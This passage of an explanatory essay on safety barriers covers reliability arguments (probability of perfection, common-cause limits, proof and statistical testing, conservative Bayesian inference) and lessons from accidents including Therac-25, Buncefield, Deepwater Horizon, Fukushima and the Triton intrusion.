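P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

If A has a PFD of 0.001 and there is one chance in 100 that B is imperfect, the system's PFD is at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, with no covariance term. Multiplying would not work if B had a PFD instead of a probability of imperfection, because B's failure on a particular demand is evidence that the demand is hard, and so that A may fail too.

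B is already either perfect or imperfect, but its imperfection can still be given a probability, pB. Zhao and colleagues picture an urn containing all the programs that similar teams could have produced for this task by the same methods, and pB is the chance of drawing an imperfect one. If the urn held Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, 21 of which failed at least once, pB would be at least 0.78, and adding the second channel would lower the limit on the system's PFD by less than a quarter. The argument therefore requires B to be far more likely to be perfect than an ordinary good program.

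Littlewood and Rushby think values of pB between 0.01 and 0.0001 are credible for a very simple channel with a machine-checked proof. Tests support the claim that B is perfect as long as B passes all of them. A single failure disproves the claim, and they say the plant must then replace the whole channel.

### The limit set by shared doubts

The result assumes that assessors know pA and pB, but they have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If channel A fails a test, an assessor may suspect that the designers misunderstood the reactor, which would make a fault in B more likely too.

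Littlewood and Rushby collect all such worries in one number, C, the probability that both channels share a fault. They assume that the system is then certain to fail. With PA and PB as the assessor's estimates for the remaining cases, the limit becomes:

system PFD ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

Since C is small, this is very nearly C + PA × PB. With C at 0.00001, better channels soon stop helping:

| PA | PB | PA × PB | System PFD, at most |
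|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00001001 |

The first row is Littlewood and Rushby's example, and the second comes from a book chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*. In the third row, both channels together are 1,000 times better than in the first, but the limit on the system's PFD has only halved because almost all the remaining risk comes from C.

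The value of 0.00001 comes from the British nuclear safety regulator's principles, which recommended it as a claim limit for common-cause faults. A claim limit is the lowest probability a safety case may claim, however good the evidence looks. Across industries, British assessors commonly apply a limit of about 0.0001 or 0.00001 to any system. Littlewood and Rushby interpret these limits as an admission that some doubt about the requirements always remains. They believe an assessor could justify a much lower C, perhaps one in 10 million, if C covered only shared faults. They keep the higher figure because C must also cover any other link between the assessor's beliefs about A and B.

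Zhao and colleagues cite a claimed PFD of one in a billion for the combined safety systems of the UK version of the European Pressurised Reactor. That is 10,000 times lower than the limit for common-cause faults. With a claim limit of 0.00001 and the heated vessel's present demand rate, the plant could not claim to meet the target of one rupture in 100 million years, however many barriers it added.

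### The cost of spurious action

Sizewell B can respond to danger by shutting down. An aircraft's control system has to keep working, so designers often pair a complex component that does the job with a simple monitor that raises an alarm. Another system then takes over. An aviation guideline, ARP 4754, suggests that such a pair can reach the highest level of assurance if only the monitor meets that level and the complex component meets one two steps lower. But the monitor can also raise a false alarm, and Littlewood and Rushby's formula counts the cost of both kinds of failure:

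risk per year ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + S × P₂)

The first half covers missed dangers, and the second covers spurious action:

- c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a missed danger and of a spurious action;
- M₁ and M₂ are the yearly rates of each caused by parts that the component and the monitor share, such as a sensor;
- F is how often the complex component fails dangerously;
- P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss dangers;
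- P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that makes it act spuriously, and S is how often it does so if it has one.

The vessel's controller and trip form such a pair. Suppose a rupture costs £50 million, the controller fails dangerously 0.2 times a year, P₁ is 0.0003, and shared parts cause 0.00004 ruptures a year. The first half is then 50,000,000 × (0.00004 + 0.00006) = £5,000 a year. Now suppose a spurious trip loses a batch worth £20,000, shared parts cause 0.05 spurious trips a year, P₂ is 0.1, and a faulty trip would act spuriously twice a year. The second half is then 20,000 × (0.05 + 0.2), also £5,000 a year.

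Suppose the plant switches to a liquid that sets solid in the pipes when the heat goes off, so that each spurious trip costs £400,000. Spurious trips then cost £100,000 a year, 20 times as much as ruptures. The trip is still worth having, because without it ruptures would cost £10 million a year. But the plant should next reduce spurious trips, even if that slightly raises the chance of a missed demand.

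The monitor can miss a danger only if the controller has already failed, which is rare, but it can act spuriously at any time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore conclude that a P₁ of about 0.001 already reduces the risk considerably, but that P₂ may have to be as low as one in a million if false alarms are expensive and nothing is known about S. Testing the monitor without seeing a failure can show that S is small, which relaxes the requirement on P₂.

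The formula covers only design faults, not worn or broken hardware, which Littlewood and Rushby consider better understood. It also assumes that the monitor checks the right thing. On American Airlines Flight 903, the monitor followed its rule when it blanked the displays, but the condition it checked for was a poor sign of a faulty sensor. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this type of monitor was probably unsuitable there. They think one would work well for a fuel system such as G-VATL's, because a false alarm only sends the pilots through a standard checklist.

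### Can anyone estimate the probability of perfection?

Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in estimating the probability that a channel is imperfect, so they have little idea what values assessors would choose. Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that needs no number for C and no judgement about how the beliefs are linked. If an assessor is 95 percent sure that pA is below 0.0001 and 90 percent sure that pB is below 0.0001, the doubts of 5 and 10 percent add up to 15 percent. The assessor can then be at least 85 percent sure that the system's PFD is below 0.00000001.

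That leaves up to 15 percent for cases in which the PFD could be anything. Zhao and colleagues show how much such doubts matter when the assessor needs an average PFD instead. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that pA is below 0.00001, and 95 percent sure that pB is below 0.01, can claim an average of only about 0.05. This is because, in the worst case, both 5 percent doubts prove justified together, and the system then always fails. If the assessor can also rule out a pA above 0.001 and a pB above 0.1, the average falls to about 0.000005.

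Zhao and colleagues also dealt with a difficulty in the idea of perfection itself. A long run of successful tests may mean that the channel is perfect, or only that it fails extremely rarely. In the worst case, even endless successful tests would not make perfection more likely. They therefore call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its PFD is below some tiny value ε. For a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of 0.0001 gives a 99 percent chance of no failure in its whole life. If pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the limit becomes:

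system PFD ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

In an illustration based loosely on Knight and Leveson's programs, with ε set to one in a million, increasing the number of successful tests from 100,000 to 10 million left the bound on the probability of imperfection at 0.76 but lowered the bound on the probability that the channel was not quasi-perfect from 0.74 to 0.00014. The section "How can a barrier's reliability be demonstrated?" covers how many tests a plant can run in practice.

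A reviewer of their paper doubted that any of this would help in practice. The reviewer argued that assessors who would not describe their beliefs in full, knowing they might have to defend them in court, would be no more willing to guess a few points on the same curve, since an error would have the same consequences. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the task remains difficult, but argued that two or three numbers are much easier to justify than a complete description, and that every later step in their calculation is conservative. They added that an assessor who cannot supply even those numbers should refuse, because that assessor cannot make a trustworthy claim about the system.

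The reply defends the method well, but it does not show that assessors' estimates are right. If an assessor puts pB at 0.01 and the true value is 0.1, the cautious steps that follow may not make up for the error. An assessor who refuses to estimate pB can still use the tested PFD of channel A. If either channel can shut the plant down alone, adding B cannot make a missed demand more likely, so the system's PFD is no worse than A's. At Sizewell B, that would mean claiming a PFD of 0.001 and treating the hard-wired channel as an unquantified benefit.

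## How can a barrier's reliability be demonstrated?

The heated vessel's trip can fail because a part has worn out or because its design is wrong, and engineers need different evidence for each. Relays weld shut at unpredictable times, but manufacturers make so many that engineers can estimate the failure rate from past failures. A design fault, such as a programming error, is in the trip from the first day. Engineers correct the design faults they find, so they usually have no failure record to count. They have to estimate how likely it is that a fault remains and how often a real demand would trigger it.

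### Hardware: failure rates and proof tests

A proof test is a periodic check for faults that would otherwise stay hidden until a demand. Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures and τ the time between tests. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the barrier has failed is about λ × *t*. This chance climbs steadily from zero just after one test to λ × τ just before the next, so its average is half the final value:

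average PFD = ½ × λ × τ

If the trip's parts together have 4.6 hidden dangerous failures per million hours, the trip fails about once in 25 years. With yearly tests, its PFD is ½ × 0.0000046 × 8,760 = 0.02. With quarterly tests it is 0.005, which moves the same equipment from SIL 1 to SIL 2. To reach the vessel's target of 0.0005, technicians would have to test the trip every nine days, so the plant would do better to buy more reliable parts or add a second barrier.

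The formula holds only if each test finds every hidden failure and technicians repair it at once. Many tests are less thorough. A technician might feed an electrical signal into the trip in place of the sensor's, which shows that the relay opens but not that the sensor responds to pressure. Suppose the quarterly test misses 10 percent of failures, and they stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years:

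PFD = 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × ½ × 0.0000046 × 87,600 = 0.0045 + 0.020 ≈ 0.025

That is worse than a complete test once a year. Doing the incomplete test monthly would lower the PFD only to 0.022, because almost all of the PFD now comes from failures that the test can't find.

Poor failure data affect the result just as directly, because the PFD is proportional to λ. If the failure rate comes from plants with clean liquids and the vessel's sticky solvent makes sensors fail three times as often, the true PFD is three times the calculated one. A company with 100 such trips would expect its proof tests to find about four failures a year, so finding 12 would soon expose the error. But a plant with one trip could run for decades before that trip first failed.

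### Design faults: how many tests are enough?

Repeating the same proof test every year reveals worn parts but is unlikely to reveal design faults in a program, because a program that has handled a particular pressure signal correctly will normally do so again. Engineers look for design faults with statistical testing, in which they give the barrier many different demands drawn at random from the kinds it will meet in service.

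If the barrier's PFD is *q*, the chance that it passes one random test is 1 − *q*, and the chance that it passes *N* independent tests is (1 − *q*)^*N*. For 99 percent confidence, engineers choose *N* so that a barrier with a PFD of *q* or worse would pass all the tests at most once in 100 attempts:

(1 − *q*)^*N* ≤ 0.01, which gives *N* ≈ 4.6 ÷ *q*

The number 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. For 95 percent confidence it would be 3.0. If each test takes five minutes on one test rig, the time needed is:

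| PFD to demonstrate | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence | Time on one rig |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 1.6 days |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 0.0005 (the vessel's trip) | 9,200 | 32 days |
| 0.0001 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 0.00001 | 460,000 | 4.4 years |

The barrier has to pass every test. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes how this works for nuclear protection software. If a test fails, programmers correct the fault and testing starts again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to count the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. In one case in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), an assessor who would have needed 4,602 successful demands needs 9,229 in total after a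 single failure.

### The conditions for a valid test

The calculation is simple, but the tests support the claim only under three conditions.

**Realistic demands.** The tests must contain each kind of demand in the proportion in which it occurs. After the software update in the earlier example, the vessel's trip had a PFD of 0.006 because most demands were fast. It missed only one slow demand in 10,000, so if engineers tested it with 4,600 slow demands, it would have a 63 percent chance of passing them all. If it passed, they would claim a PFD one-sixth of the true value. Random tests are also weak evidence of how a barrier would perform against an attacker, who would look for a demand it misses (see "Can a barrier carry the safety argument for a general-purpose AI system?").

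**Each test result must be judged correctly.** A person or program must decide after each test whether the barrier did its job. If the test program checks that the trip's relay opened but not how long it took, a trip that always acts too late will pass. Bishop and Povyakalo consider this condition fairly easy to meet for a reactor, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown.

Test results apply only to the version of the barrier that engineers tested, in the state in which they tested it. A software update can add a fault, and a program that slowly fills its memory may fail after a year of service even if it passed thousands of short tests. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call for an analysis of the software and the test equipment to rule out such effects. Nuclear protection systems have an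 advantage because, according to Bishop and Povyakalo, operators normally reset them after each shutdown, so the software always starts from the same state.

### 10,000 simulated emergencies

Before Sizewell B went into service, testers ran its primary protection system through 5,000 simulated demands, enough to support a PFD of 0.001 with 99 percent confidence. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) describe a larger test in detail in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*. The test covered a digital system at Idaho National Laboratory's Advanced Test Reactor, where experimenters irradiate samples in loops of pressurised water that pass through the core. The system controls each loop and shuts the reactor down if the loop's flow, pressure or temperature crosses a limit. Its design goal was a PFD of 0.0001.

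To get realistic demands, the researchers started from the reactor's risk analysis. They took 200 combinations of equipment failures that could make the reactor's power rise dangerously and drew 10,000 samples, choosing the more likely combinations more often. They also varied details such as how long a valve took to close, from 15 to 45 seconds. A simulation calculated the flow, pressure and temperature in each emergency. Another computer fed these values into the real protection system as electrical signals and recorded when the system signalled a shutdown.

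The first run was hard to interpret. The system acted early in 964 cases and late in 27, and once it apparently did not act. The researchers repeated that case 100 times without reproducing the failure and attributed it to the test equipment. They then recalibrated the equipment, removed some artificial noise from the signals and ran all 10,000 cases again. This time, 9,939 shutdowns came within the expected period, 45 came late and 16 early. Most of these anomalies disappeared when the researchers corrected for small inaccuracies in the electrical modules that carried the signals. Four shutdowns were still early, by at most 0.2 seconds.

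Chu and colleagues counted no software failures and estimated an average PFD of 0.0001, which matched the goal. A 99 percent confidence limit is more demanding than that average. By the formula above, 10,000 successes support a PFD no lower than 0.00046 at that confidence level.

The estimate also depends on whether the 45 late shutdowns count as successes. If they were counted as failures, the average PFD would be 0.0046, 46 times as high. The researchers had good reason not to blame the software, since they had allowed the system only half a second to respond and its requirements allowed at least 0.78 seconds. But some of the inaccurate modules belonged to the protection system itself, so the delays could recur in service.

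The apparent failure to act is harder to dismiss because the two computers were not synchronised, so a repeated test did not always give the same result. If the failure depended on a timing coincidence that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a series of 100 repeats would miss it nine times out of ten. Counting it as one real failure in 10,000 would double the estimated PFD. The study also simulated the reactor only at full power and used a simplified model of the loop, and Chu and colleagues say the effect of such simplifications is difficult to quantify.

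### Why testing cannot show extremely low failure rates

Some systems need far lower failure rates than a reactor's protection system. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a failure that would bring down an airliner should not occur in the whole life of an aircraft type, which may be a billion flights. The limit is therefore about one such failure in a billion hours. With no other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has about a 50% chance of surviving another *n*. Even this weak assurance for a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

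In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this problem. They examined direct testing and two possible alternatives to it.

Reliability growth models predict a program's future failure rate from the way its failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. Butler and Finelli found that these models did not remove the need for excessive testing.

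Another approach was to combine several separately written programs and multiply their failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently. Experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, because checking that two programs fail together only once in a billion hours takes billions of hours, as does testing a single program to that rate. Knight and Leveson could measure dependence between their student-written programs only because those programs failed together often enough to count.

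Butler and Finelli's argument does not rule out building software this reliable. Airliners have a good safety record, and regulators do certify them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that regulators rely on a detailed examination of how engineers designed and built the system, as well as on testing.

### What a barrier makes testable

A barrier can make a strict safety target practical to demonstrate. The vessel's rupture rate must not exceed 0.0001 per year. Without a trip, engineers relying on operating experience alone would need 4.6 ÷ 0.0001 = 46,000 years without a dangerous controller failure to show with 99 percent confidence that the vessel meets this limit.

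With the trip, they can support two weaker claims instead:

- The trip faces at most 0.2 demands a year. This takes 4.6 ÷ 0.2 = 23 years of operation without a demand, or 2.3 years at a company with ten identical vessels. If demands do occur in that time, the company needs a longer record or has to claim a higher rate.
- The trip's PFD is at most 0.0005. For design faults, this takes 9,200 tests, or about a month.

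Multiplying the two limits gives 0.0001 ruptures a year. The engineers are 99 percent confident in each limit, so they can be at least 98 percent confident in the result, provided that the tests used the right mix of demands and that hardware failures leave enough of the PFD budget.

Most of the saving in test time comes from skipping the time between demands. If a trip starts each demand in the same state, testers need to test it only for the few minutes in which it acts. They cannot skip the controller's uneventful weeks, because a failure may depend on what happened during them.

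The saving disappears if the barrier's target is too strict. Demonstrating a PFD of 0.00001 would take more than four years of testing on one rig, and any failure in that time would invalidate the result. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". A barrier argument that relies on testing must therefore depend on no more than modest reliability.

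Engineers sometimes cannot test the barrier as a whole. At Sizewell B and the newer Hinkley Point C, only one component of the protection system was available for statistical testing. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to combine separate tests of components without assuming that they fail independently. Take a system with two channels, either of which can shut the plant down. The system fails only on demands that defeat both channels, and either channel tested alone would also fail on such a demand. Engineers can therefore add together the tests of the two channels, as long as each test uses a fresh random demand. If each channel passes 2,300 tests, the combined 4,600 tests support a system PFD of 0.001.

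### What a formal proof adds

Even 46,000 tests cover only a small part of the situations a complicated program might face. A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by a computer, that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Exhaustive testing can show the same thing for a very simple barrier. If the trip's logic receives the pressure as a 12-bit number and has no memory of earlier readings, technicians can test all 4,096 values.

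A proof can therefore support a much stronger claim than any feasible number of random tests. If it had no gaps, the barrier's PFD from design faults would be zero. But the proof may rest on a mistake:

- The specification may be wrong, for example because it gives too high a pressure limit.
- The sensor, processor or relay may not behave as the proof assumes.
- The program that checks the proof, or the compiler that translates the software for the processor, may contain a fault.

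Bloomfield and Rushby think assumptions about a system's surroundings are often the most difficult and error-prone part of the engineering process. They think the argument should rely more on proof and other analysis as the stakes rise, with testing used to check the assumptions behind that analysis. For the trip, a proof could cover every reading the logic might receive, while tests with real pressure could show whether the readings are right.

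The possible gaps also mean that a proof alone does not give a PFD. Littlewood and Rushby treat a proof as one reason to assign a channel a low probability of imperfection, but they also want high confidence that the formal specification captures the critical properties.

The British nuclear regulator requires both kinds of evidence. The supplier must show "production excellence", which includes following the relevant standards, and independent measures are then needed to build confidence in the finished system. EDF Energy (2024), a nuclear operator, lists analysis of the program's code, proof-test records and black-box testing among the possible measures. The operator or its agent carries out these measures, so that an error in the supplier's checks is less likely to affect both parts of the case.

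### Combining prior evidence with tests

Bayesian inference can combine these kinds of evidence in one calculation. An assessor starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible PFD is before testing, and updates it with the test results. The prior is hard to specify. An assessor may have good grounds for being 95 percent sure that a simple barrier has no design faults, but no idea how to spread the other 5 percent over the possible PFDs.

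Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this choice. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the worst result. Let *p* be the probability that the barrier has no faults, and *x* its PFD if it does have some. After *k* successful demands, the chance that it will also handle the next *m* is:

(*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)^(*k* + *m*)) ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)^*k*)

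The calculation then finds the value of *x* that makes this chance lowest. A very high PFD would almost certainly have caused failures in the tests, and a very low PFD would be unlikely to cause failures later, so the worst value lies between them. For 1,000 past demands and 10,000 future ones, with *p* at 95 percent, the worst value is about one failure in 4,000 demands.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb that if an assessor is 95 percent sure a system has no faults, then after *n* hours without a failure it is likely to survive another 10*n* hours. With the same confidence, the formula gives a system that has met 1,000 demands without failure at least a 96 percent chance of meeting the next 10,000. The chance would be only 9 percent for an assessor who began with a uniform prior, treating every PFD from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

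Most of that 96 percent comes from the prior, however, which alone would have made the assessor 95 percent sure of success. The tests matter more when the target is higher. To be 99 percent sure of handling the next 10,000 demands, this assessor needs about 14,000 successful tests, while an assessor with the uniform prior needs about 990,000.

Salako and Muhammad worked out a general solution for assessors who state their beliefs as probabilities for several ranges of PFD. It also covers cases in which the software failed during the tests. One of their examples shows how much a prior can contribute unnoticed. With the uniform prior, 4,602 successful demands justify 99 percent confidence in the next 46. They then kept only three facts from that prior: the probabilities that the PFD is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. In the worst case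 that fits these facts, the assessor needs 46,861 successful demands. The full uniform prior requires only about a tenth as many because it also fixes how the probability is spread within each range, a detail the evidence may not support.

With this method, if the assessor has stated only how likely the barrier is to be free of faults, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. The failure shows that the barrier has faults, and the assessor has not ruled out a probability of failure on demand close to 1. To keep any claim after a failure, the assessor needs evidence beforehand that the barrier is very reliable even if it has faults.

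Salako and Muhammad also assume that demands are independent of each other, although in practice failures may cluster. They cite earlier work by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from independence changed the results considerably. They acknowledge that for very high reliability the stated beliefs strongly influence the answer, so the method helps only where someone can justify those beliefs.

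Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an operator could use this method to build a claim in stages, which they call bootstrapping. In its first year, a new system might run for only 100,000 hours across all its copies. For an assessor with strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies could complete in six weeks, could be enough to support a claim about that year. If the system then runs for the year without failure, that record supports a claim about the second year, when more copies are in use.

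Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that bootstrapping exposes the first users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at first, but they consider the method ethical if that initial risk is already tolerable and experience only lowers the estimate. They report that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence, but not when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Each stage also relies on the future resembling the past, so after a software update the operator has to show that the earlier hours are still valid evidence.

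## What have accidents shown about relying on barriers?

A barrier argument has four premises: the barrier is reliable enough, it covers the danger, the components on each side meet their conditions, and the barrier does not fail together with the part it contains. In each of five well-known cases between 1985 and 2017, at least one of these premises was false. Some researchers draw the stronger conclusion from such cases that the safety of a complex system cannot rest on any single component.

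### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the standard account from lawsuits and government files.

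The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, and its turntable had to be in a different position for each. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. The manufacturer, AECL, chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied instead on software that one programmer had developed over several years.

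In March 1986, an operator setting up a radiation treatment in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming fault made the software miss changes during most of that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second instead of the intended 180, and he died five months later. The display indicated an underdose because the intense beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose. Three weeks after this accident, the same fault fatally injured another patient at the same hospital.

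The assumption that the barriers were independent failed because the Therac-25's software both set up the beam and had most of the responsibility for stopping a dangerous one. No separate barrier protected the patient from the software's faults. AECL's 1983 safety analysis did not reveal the problem because it left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 0.00000000001, without giving a reason.

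The Therac-20 contained the same software fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that whenever a new class of students began using his Therac-20, it blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he found that certain sequences of corrections at the keyboard caused this. The fault killed patients on the Therac-25 but was only a nuisance on the Therac-20, whose protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

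### Buncefield: a switch that its own test could disable

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room, and an independent high-level switch was supposed to close the valves if the tank became too full. At 3:05 a.m., the gauge stuck. Its three alarms used the same reading, so none sounded. The switch did not respond either, and at 5:37 petrol began to spill from the roof. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, soon after six o'clock. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

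According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, the switch was inoperable because it lacked a padlock. Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever, which set off the alarm as rising fuel would. The lever then had to return to horizontal, because the switch could not detect a high level if the lever dropped any lower. The padlock should have held the lever in place, but the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it.

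The barrier was therefore not reliable enough, even though its parts had not worn out. The usual formula for a barrier's probability of failure on demand (PFD) assumes that every test leaves the barrier working. At Buncefield, a test could disable the switch, after which it would fail on every demand until someone noticed. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, notes that maintenance tests indicated the switch worked, while the operating staff said it didn't.

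The gauge did not meet its conditions either. It stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December, a rate of about 50 times a year. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and they did not always record the fault. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. A safety argument that assumed one dangerous gauge failure in 11 years would have been badly wrong, even though the gauge would not have caused an overflow every time it stuck.

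### Deepwater Horizon: a pipe in the wrong place

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The crew had misinterpreted a test and believed cement had sealed the bottom of the well. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), the only physical barrier left was the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed. It included a blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well.

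Two control units, called the blue and yellow pods, could each trigger the ram in an emergency. Wrong wiring had drained a battery in the blue pod, so the pod could not work. The yellow pod had a different wiring fault, which made two coils in a valve oppose each other. But a battery in the yellow pod was also flat, so only one of the coils worked and the valve opened. The emergency system probably operated that day only because the yellow pod's two faults cancelled each other out.

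The ram then closed only partly. It could cut a pipe in the centre of the well, but this pipe had buckled and lay to one side. Investigators disagree about when and why the pipe buckled. A federal panel, quoted in Deep Sea News' *BOEMRE Final Report on Deepwater Horizon*, thought the ram had met the off-centre pipe on either 20 or 22 April, and that the flow from the well or the pipe's own weight had bent it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* places the buckling in the first minutes of the blowout. A writer for the trade publication Hart Energy questioned whether the board's explanation had better support than the others.

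In each official account, the barrier did not cover the danger because it could not handle an off-centre pipe. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB reports unrecognized pipe buckling added to Macondo oil spill* adds that the preventer could not reliably cut the thicker pipe used for most of the drilling before 20 April. If the board is right about the timing, the barrier was also not independent of the emergency it was needed for, because that emergency moved the pipe out of the ram's reach.

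Better testing could have exposed the faults in the pods. According to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*, the crew regularly tested the parts of the preventer needed for daily drilling, but neither the rig's owner nor BP regularly tested the emergency systems for hidden faults.

### Fukushima: one flood, many backups

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it must still be cooled to stay safe. *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Omoto, 2016) describes how the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out both AC and DC power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut the reactors off from the sea, which absorbed their heat. Some cooling systems could run for a time on the reactors' own heat. When they failed too, the fuel melted and produced hydrogen, which exploded.

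The Fukushima plant had many layers of protection, but one flood could disable several of them. The false premise here was that no single event would both create the need for the barriers and disable them. In findings reproduced in SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, the International Atomic Energy Agency calls for layers that are independent and varied enough that one hazard cannot challenge all of them at once.

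The Japan Times (2015) reports that the agency criticised the operator and the regulators for failing to prevent the accident even though they knew a large tsunami might hit the plant. They had also not fully evaluated some of the plant's weaknesses with a probabilistic safety assessment, which the agency's standards recommend.

Omoto points out that the design basis alone does not show how far conditions can exceed it before the fuel is damaged. He calls this limit the cliff edge. For instance, if every backup generator stands at the same height, a flood slightly above that height disables them all, even though one just below it does no harm. An average PFD does not show this difference.

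### Triton: intruders in the safety system

In 2017, intruders broke into the computer network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached the programmable controllers of its safety system. They installed malware, now known as Triton, that could change how the controllers worked. Engineers discovered the intrusion after some controllers went into a safe failure mode and shut down part of the plant.

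The safety argument rested on the false premise that nobody who reached the plant's other computers could also alter the barrier. An intruder who controls both the process and its safety system can create a demand and disable the barrier at the same moment. A PFD calculated from random hardware failures does not account for this risk. The controllers' safe response to an internal fault did help, but a more careful intruder might not have caused that fault. The intruder could not have reached a relay-based trip without a network connection in the same way.

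### Can an accident happen when every component works?

Better padlocks, wiring and network security might have prevented some of these accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that such repairs miss a more basic problem. She and Turner wrote that most accidents are "system accidents", which come from complex interactions between components and activities. In *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), she adds that almost all software-related accidents involved mistakes in the requirements, not in the code, though the Therac-25 was unusual in this respect.

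The heated vessel illustrates the difference. Suppose the plant adds steam heating, which the controller turns on whenever the electric heater loses power, so that a power cut will not ruin a batch. One day an unusually large batch pushes the pressure to the limit. The trip cuts power to the heater, the controller turns on the steam, and the pressure keeps rising until the vessel bursts. The trip, the controller and the steam valve all worked as specified. Testing the trip thousands of times on its own would not have revealed the problem.

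Leveson concludes from cases like this that safety is a property of the whole system and that nobody can judge a component safe in isolation. Her hazard analysis method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), examines the commands and feedback between equipment, people and organisations. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) applies her related method for accidents. Its diagrams cover the switch and the valve as well as the supervisors, the managers, the company's head office and the defect log that should have connected them.

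Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who support barriers, report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure to check the system against its safety requirements. They attribute all accidents of modern aircraft to faults in establishing those requirements, sometimes together with wider organisational failures. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the requirements for the flight control software did not cover the failure of a single sensor. In the fuel emergency on the Airbus G-VATL, a warning system also followed a faulty specification.

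### Defining the barrier by the dangerous state

One reply to Leveson is that a barrier does not need to recognise the interaction that caused the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defining a "viability domain", the range of conditions in which a system stays safe, and adding a guard that keeps the system within it. The guard needs only a few external measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with monitoring an animal's health through its temperature, breathing and heart rate.

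The repair of the Therac-25 followed this approach. AECL added a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse of dangerously high radiation, whatever had caused it. Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, had written that he would not be surprised by further software errors, but he was confident that the new hardware and software safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

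There was already some reason to think the approach could protect against unknown faults. In January 1987, before AECL had installed the changes planned after the Tyler accidents, a different software fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. Leveson and Turner quote an AECL quality manager who said the planned changes would have prevented it. This is only the manufacturer's opinion, and AECL had earlier told hospitals that overdoses were impossible.

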